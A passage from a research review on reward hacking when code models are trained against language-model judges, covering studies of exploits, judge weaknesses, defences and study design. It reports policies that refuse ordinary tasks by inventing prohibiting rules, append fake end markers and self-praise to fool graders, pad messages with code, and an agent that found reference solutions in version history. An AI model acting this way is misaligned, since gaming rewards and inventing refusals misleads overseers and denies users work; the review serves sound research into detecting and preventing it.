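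Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Wang and colleagues compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the task. Training without any bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instruction following and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health.

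| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if good responses already tended to contain it, probably because the ordinary reward for quality also made the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

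Some features also spread more slowly after the policy had found them. The fixed format was the only exploited feature that did not spread rapidly within 100 steps. It was also harder for the policy to produce on request. When asked for each feature directly, the policy produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Both findings matter for code. Documentation and small functions are easy to write and often accompany good programs, so a judge that overrates them would reward something the policy already has reason to produce. However, the added bias was large and perfectly consistent, while a natural bias would probably be weaker and might disappear when the code changed slightly.

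### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned the first two conditions for an exploit into a prediction. They call it exposure, the number of times per training step that the judge can be expected to reward a flawed pattern:

exposure = N × p × f.

N is the number of responses in a step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of such responses that it wrongly accepts.

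Suppose a code judge grades 256 rollouts per step. The policy writes documentation that adds nothing in 10% of them, and the judge wrongly rewards it 40% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.10 × 0.40, or about 10 wrongly rewarded rollouts per step. Comments praising the code appear in only 0.1% of rollouts, but the judge wrongly rewards them 90% of the time, so their exposure is about 0.2. The judge is more vulnerable to these comments than to useless documentation, but fixing this is less urgent because the policy rarely writes them.

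Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, including bare punctuation, unsupported claims of correctness and text made to look like instructions to the grader. On its own, the policy gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts before reinforcement learning began.

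The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent flawed pattern in only two. In six further runs, the researchers added just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked them differently. The pattern with higher exposure took hold first in all six.

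A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded 98% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, and a related judge graded 93% correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would not have revealed this weakness, because those answers seldom consist of punctuation.

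Exposure predicts only which exploit takes hold first. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted the second more often. Once most responses in a group contain the same exploit, it gives them little advantage over the others, and an exploit that the judge accepts more often can replace it. Blocking a pattern may only change which one takes hold first. When the researchers blocked the winning pattern in two runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

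All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where the judges accepted about two-thirds of responses, an accepted response received an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

This may not hold for a judge of code quality behind a correctness gate. A worthless program would fail the gate, so an exploit would have to be part of a working solution. Its effect could be greatest on easy tasks, where every rollout passes and the solutions are about equally good, because even a small bias in the judge's scores then determines the advantages.

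The main weakness of this evidence is that the patterns had to be added artificially. The three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. However, a code policy can produce superfluous documentation or redundant checks without such additions, as the agent's string-slicing function showed.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested, on general instructions, whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller judges and checked the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

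Policies trained against non-reasoning judges learned to get nearly perfect scores from them. GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then faster. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from a policy based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), they found that it was exploiting the judge with the same strategy throughout. The policy refused to do the task, invented a usage rule that prohibited it, and added a false end-of-response marker followed by an assessment that the refusal was correct. For example, it refused to write a short essay about habits that lead to success.

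GPT-OSS-120B gave these refusals high scores. Its instructions already warned against attempts to manipulate it, but it failed to detect the pattern even after the researchers added warnings about this particular strategy. The refusals also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge. On creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. OpenAI made both judges, so these results don't show that the strategy would fool judges from other companies.

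The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed responses did not indicate that a policy would learn to exploit them. The table reports agreement as 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure used in the surveys of Java developers.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Result according to GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
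| The same, with a rubric for each task | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Hacking, as with no reasoning |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Kept rising, through invented refusals |

Rubrics raised the judge's agreement but did not stop the hacking. Policies scored well with GPT-OSS-120B only when the smaller judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so reasoning alone was not enough. This may be because the smaller judge picked up some of GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its standards. A policy that learned to exploit the smaller judge would then have learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B too.

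In code, a correctness gate would reject a refusal because it contains no working program. The policy's habit of appending an assessment of its own work is more worrying, since comments are a natural place for such an assessment and tests ignore them. The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of checking results with a second language model. If nobody had read the responses, the invented refusals would have counted as a large improvement.

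### Code in an assistant's messages

The case closest to code is in an appendix to *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that use simulated phone apps. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges flexible content, such as the text of a message. Froger, Andrews and colleagues also used this combined checker as the reward in reinforcement learning.

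Some tasks required the agent to search the apps and then send the user one message with the answer. During training, the agent learned to fill these messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, and its message included template code for going through the events and attendees. This material caused the judge to pass answers that it should have failed.

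Froger and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They added a general check on message style, which stopped the problem in later experiments. The exploit arose in tasks that required only one action that the checker would examine, so the language model's verdict on the message mattered a lot.

This observed exploit used code against a language-model judge, but the judge was not grading the code's quality. It suggests that complexity can cause a judge to misread code as well as to prefer it. A readability judge might be less vulnerable because it has been told to look for unnecessary complexity. But it might also fail to follow a sufficiently complicated program and grade it on superficial signs of care instead.

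### Likely exploits of a code-quality judge

None of these experiments trained a policy on a readability judge for ordinary code and recorded the exploits the policy learned, so the equivalents below are mostly conjectures. "Observed" means that a policy learned the pattern during training.

| Pattern | What it would exploit | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that assert the code's quality | Judge error | Conjectured for code quality | Moon and colleagues found that a claim of correctness misled judges of fixed programs. Wang and colleagues observed learned self-praise in prose. |
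| Needless splitting into small functions | Rubric omission | Conjectured | The split version of `paid_total` satisfies the criteria for names and single purpose. |
| Decorative documentation | Omission, or judge error if the rubric asks for useful documentation | Conjectured | Answers to medical questions grew longer under rubrics that mostly rewarded content. |
| A private helper that resembles the library's | Judge error | Conjectured | Judges in medicine and science often accepted something merely related to the criterion. |
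| Redundant checks and error handling | Rubric omission | Conjectured | METR found redundant type checks in an agent's code, but not as a result of training on a judge. |
| Complex code in place of a plain answer | Judge error | Observed in an assistant's messages | Froger and colleagues |
| Empty programs | Omission of any requirement to work | Observed with an analyzer as the reward | Yao and colleagues |

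Documentation, small functions and redundant checks are the exploits most likely to appear first. Coding models already produce all three, so training has more chances to reinforce them, and a judge may reward them because each is sometimes good practice. Comments that praise the code are more conspicuous, but the starting policy should produce them less often.

The ordinary patterns would also be harder to notice. A developer who reads a few rollouts would spot a comment addressed to the judge, but could easily accept one more docstring or helper function as a matter of taste. The damage might show only in the average, as programs became longer and harder to read. More documentation wouldn't prove reward hacking, since the original code may have needed it. Someone would have to find out whether the additions helped readers.

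### What this means for the fourth premise

The evidence gives little reason to assume the fourth premise of the case for these judges, that their ranking would still hold for code from a policy trained to maximize their scores. In several experiments on prose and mathematics, the judge's score stopped reflecting the intended quality during training, even for some judges that had agreed well with the standard beforehand. No comparable experiment has tested the premise for code quality.

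Training against the weak medical judge produced real gains on HealthBench until step 200, and the strong judge kept producing them for much longer. With a capable judge, a correctness gate and a short run, training could plausibly make code easier to read before the policy found a flaw in the judge to exploit. How long that lasted would depend on the policy's habits as well as the judge's mistakes, so a judge that was safe with one policy might not be safe with another.

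A better judge can make the premise more plausible only to the extent that the rubric describes what developers want. Where the rubric doesn't, even a judge that applies it perfectly would score the wrong program higher.

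## Protecting the grader and checking the result

Researchers have tested most defences against reward hacking on medical, scientific or general questions rather than on code. One exception is a method Cognition applied to its coding tasks before training SWE-1.5.

### Attacking the grader before training

Teo and colleagues describe a method they call reward hardening, in which human experts try to get good grades for solutions that don't deserve them, so that Cognition can close the loopholes before a policy learns to exploit them. According to the company, several rounds of this exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly lowered the false positive rate. It called these results early and said hardening "requires further research".

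The announcement gives no figures, so the false positive rate could have fallen, for example, from 30% to 20% or from 30% to 2%. The only gaps it mentions are in tests. FrontierCode's developers attacked their own rubrics in a similar way, but neither project shows how well a hardened judge of code quality holds up in training.

Better tests still help a quality judge, because they make it harder for incorrect code to pass the correctness gate. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 28.5% had tests weak enough to pass an incorrect patch. Such a patch would get through the gate and, if neatly written, collect the full quality reward. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models' success rates were 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people had rated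 equally difficult, so some of those successes were probably false.

An expert could test a readability judge by submitting the version of `paid_total` that spreads one sum over four functions. If the judge scored it as high as the one-line version, the rubric would need another criterion. This method only catches problems the expert thinks to try, and a policy may produce others. Reading the highest-scoring programs from a short trial run would help, because they show what the judge rewards in code the policy already writes.

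### Stronger judges and panels

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. In the medical and scientific experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it also reduced the decline in answer quality, but the policies still ended up worse than the model they started from. When the reference panel judged without the rubric, it found that overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

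How often a judge gives undeserved credit matters more than its overall agreement with experts, because training reinforces whatever earns credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one model the researchers considered, wrongly failed only 1% of the medical criteria but wrongly passed 37%. A good judge does not have to be the largest one available, since GPT-OSS-20B wrongly passed 5.0%, compared with 4.8% for the 120-billion-parameter version. But these rates come from fixed answers, and the researchers trained only with the larger version, so the smaller one might still be easier to exploit.

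Using several judges works if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges credits a useless comment 10% of the time. Requiring all three to agree cuts undeserved credit to 0.1% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they all credit the same useless comments. Some useful comments also lose credit under this rule. If each judge independently recognizes 90% of useful comments, only 73% get credit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on trained reward models in which combining several reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

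### Changing what earns the reward

An extra criterion can fill a gap in the rubric, which a stronger judge or a panel cannot do. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RIFL that adds a fixed set of criteria penalizing known tricks. Froger and colleagues similarly used a check on message style, which stopped an assistant from filling its messages with code. Such a criterion works only if the judge can recognize the trick. For example, GPT-OSS-120B kept accepting a policy's invented refusals even after researchers had warned it about them.

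For code, a criterion could penalize helper functions that have only one caller and wrap a single expression. A script could check this criterion, which would catch the needless splitting in `paid_total`. It would also penalize a helper that gives a clear name to an obscure condition, so a developer would have to decide whether the criterion was worth using. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the policy soon found another, so one round of new criteria may not be enough.

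The trainer can also revise the rubric during training. The researchers at Scale point to methods that compare pairs of responses and write new criteria as the policy changes. For a code model, the trainer could compare programs from steps 0 and 200, notice that the later ones contain twice as many docstrings, and add a criterion against them if developers found the extra ones useless. After such a change, a score of 0.8 no longer means what it did before. The judge therefore needs to grade all rollouts in a group with the same version of the rubric, and tracking progress requires a copy that never changes.

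Yang and colleagues tested a way to vary the reward criteria during training that takes less computation. For each group of rollouts, their software leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All the rollouts in the group share one selection, and the software draws a new one at the next step. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

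The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently scored the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy over 600 steps.

| Domain | Criteria left out | Best independent score | Average independent score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
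| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 97.8 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 96.3 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. In science, the independent score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Smaller models also benefited in most settings, though the smallest gained nothing in medicine from leaving out half the criteria.

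Dropout is less effective when criteria are similar. If three criteria all reward comments and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the independent score further. Dropout can't correct a judge that scores long programs higher on every criterion, and it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. With the four-item rubric from the string-slicing example, it could leave out only one item at a time.

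### Limiting drift

Another defence is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × D(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two distribute probability over possible programs. In the policy that maximizes this objective, a program with reward r has its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. If a pattern adds Δ to the reward and changes nothing else, its odds therefore grow by a factor of e^(Δ/β).

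Suppose comments praising the code appear in 1% of programs and add 0.01 to the reward. With the penalty coefficient β of 0.001 that Robeyns used, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of such comments by about 22,000 and include them in more than 99% of programs. A β of 0.1 would hold them at 1.1%. But the penalty also restrains real improvements, so at that β, one that adds ten times as much reward would rise only from 1% to 2.7% of programs. These numbers are only an illustration, because GRPO also rescales rewards and training normally ends long before the optimum.

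Wang and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in the eight runs where they planted a bias in the reward, and six of those runs still ended in hacking.

### Knowing when to stop

In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the independent score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same answers kept climbing to 72%. A constant bias in either judge cannot explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. Stopping at the peak would have kept a score of 31.2, higher than the late average with dropout. In science, the advantage of stopping was about ten points. The peak score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 noisy readings, but in these runs stopping at the right time helped more than dropout did.

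The independent judge cost about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only periodically. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, generated ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

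This signal can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the difference kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that reads the training logs. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut that might explain the rising scores, and counts how often that shortcut appears. In five of six runs, the best version dated the onset of hacking to within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps off. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. For code, comparing early and late programs could reveal a slow build-up of docstrings and helper functions that looks harmless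 in any single program.

A score used to decide when to stop training is no longer fully held out, because the chosen checkpoint's high score is partly due to chance. The final check needs a different measure.

### When the reward improves and the ratings do not

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* gives an example from the reinforcement learning of one of the company's coding models. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, and without them the gain would have looked like progress. The agent had found the reference solutions in version history that Poolside had left in the task environments.

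A gap between a quality reward and people's opinion can be much harder to notice. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding code that passed tests and had no analyzer findings. In the main comparison, the original and trained models each wrote four programs per task, and software chose one using the public tests and analyzer findings. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

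| Measure | Model | Original, one program | Original, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 31B | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26B | 28.89 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Judge's score | 31B | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Judge's score | 26B | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

Compared with best-of-four sampling alone, training removed 6.30 and 6.69 issues per thousand lines, about a third of the total. Human ratings rose by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The judge's score rose by more than its margin of error for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

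The issue count had looked like a good stand-in for human opinion because it closely tracked Kadam's own ratings. Perhaps the count separates clearly bad code from good code, but training removed issues that readers barely notice. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of code revisions that had satisfied a different analyzer.

Kadam's experiment shows that a reward can record a large improvement in code while people's ratings hardly change. A project that measures only its own reward can't detect this. The result doesn't prove that the reward was useless to readers, since the margin of error allows anything from a loss of 0.19 points to a gain of 0.33. The reward was also an analyzer, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a judge would fail in the same way. A judge can assess names and structure, so training on one might produce changes that developers do notice,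 but a judge can also make mistakes that a fixed rule can't.

Robeyns obtained a better result with another analyzer reward. In a blinded comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5 3B, with each pair shown in random order, annotators chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). That model's programs were also shorter on average.

Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Robeyns trained a small, older model on problems designed to expose quality faults, and compared it with a version trained without any quality signal. Kadam's comparison model already used the analyzer to select its best program. A forced choice can also register a slight preference that a five-point rating would miss. Robeyns's quality-trained model also passed more tests (69% on average, against 57%), so annotators may sometimes have chosen a program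 because it was more correct, unless both programs in each pair worked.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study of a judge-trained code model would train two versions of the same starting model, one rewarded for passing tests and the other also given the judge's score once the tests had passed. Everything else would stay the same, including the tasks and the number of updates and rollouts. Without the tests-only control, researchers couldn't separate the judge's effect from that of more reinforcement learning, which can itself change how a model writes. Robeyns had such a control, as did Kim and colleagues for music programs. Several runs of each version would be better, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance. The Scale researchers had the resources for only one run per setting.

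The study should also compare the two models using the same number of programs per task. If Kadam had compared the trained 31-billion-parameter model's best of four with a single program from the original model, training would have appeared to raise the judge's score by 0.77 points, but 0.74 of those points came from sampling four programs and choosing one. The study should therefore compare one program from each model, and then the best of four from each, with the training judge making both selections. If a single program from the judge-trained model were as good as the control's best of four, training would have removed the need to generate three extra programs per task. If training brought no improvement in either comparison, selecting among the control's programs would be simpler.

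A judge from another model family could then score every program, with and without the training rubric. This costs far less than developers' time and can show whether the gain is specific to the training judge, as most of the gain in the CodeUltraFeedback experiment seems to have been. Sun and colleagues used judges from another company for this purpose, and Kadam added one to check Claude's scores. The second judge should be one that the trainer did not use to choose the rubric or the stopping point. Even then, it may favor the same kinds of code as the training judge, so its score can't be the final result.

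For that, developers would compare pairs of programs without knowing which model wrote which. Both programs would have to pass the same thorough tests, to avoid the uncertainty in Robeyns's comparison. Some of the developers should be maintainers of the project, because outsiders may not know its conventions, and at least three developers should see each pair to show how much they agree. The study would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and almost 800 for a preference of 55%. Kadam concedes that blinding may be imperfect, since raters can sometimes recognize a technique by its style.

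The researchers should also report length, counting code and comments separately. Kadam found no code study that controls for length in a judge's reward. Length can distort other measures too. For example, padding a 20-line program that has two issues to 40 lines halves its issues per thousand lines from 100 to 50 without fixing anything, so Kadam also gives the number of issues per program. The judge-trained model's code could reasonably be longer if developers still preferred it, but developers should also compare pairs of similar length to show whether they like anything besides the extra explanation.

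Ratings still measure only how maintainable code looks. To test whether it is easier to maintain, researchers would have to ask developers who have never seen the programs to change them. Each developer would receive a working program from one of the two models and a request, such as adding a currency to a report. The researchers would record how long the change took and whether the changed program passed hidden tests. Every developer would work on code from both models, to allow for differences in speed between developers. No developer would do the same task twice, because the second attempt would be easier.

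None of the training projects described so far timed developers in this way. The nearest example is SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. According to Kadam, instructions to write good code made the programs less verbose and better structured at the start, but the programs still deteriorated just as fast with each extension. Code from a judge-trained model might follow the same pattern. If developers preferred that code but took just as long to change it, the judge would have improved how the code reads without making it easier to maintain.

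Completion times vary widely, so this part would need many sessions. Suppose that, after adjusting for the developer and the task, the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so times typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Detecting a 20% saving would then take about 80 sessions per model. At half an hour per session, comparing two models would take 80 hours of developers' time, roughly what it took to build two FrontierCode tasks.
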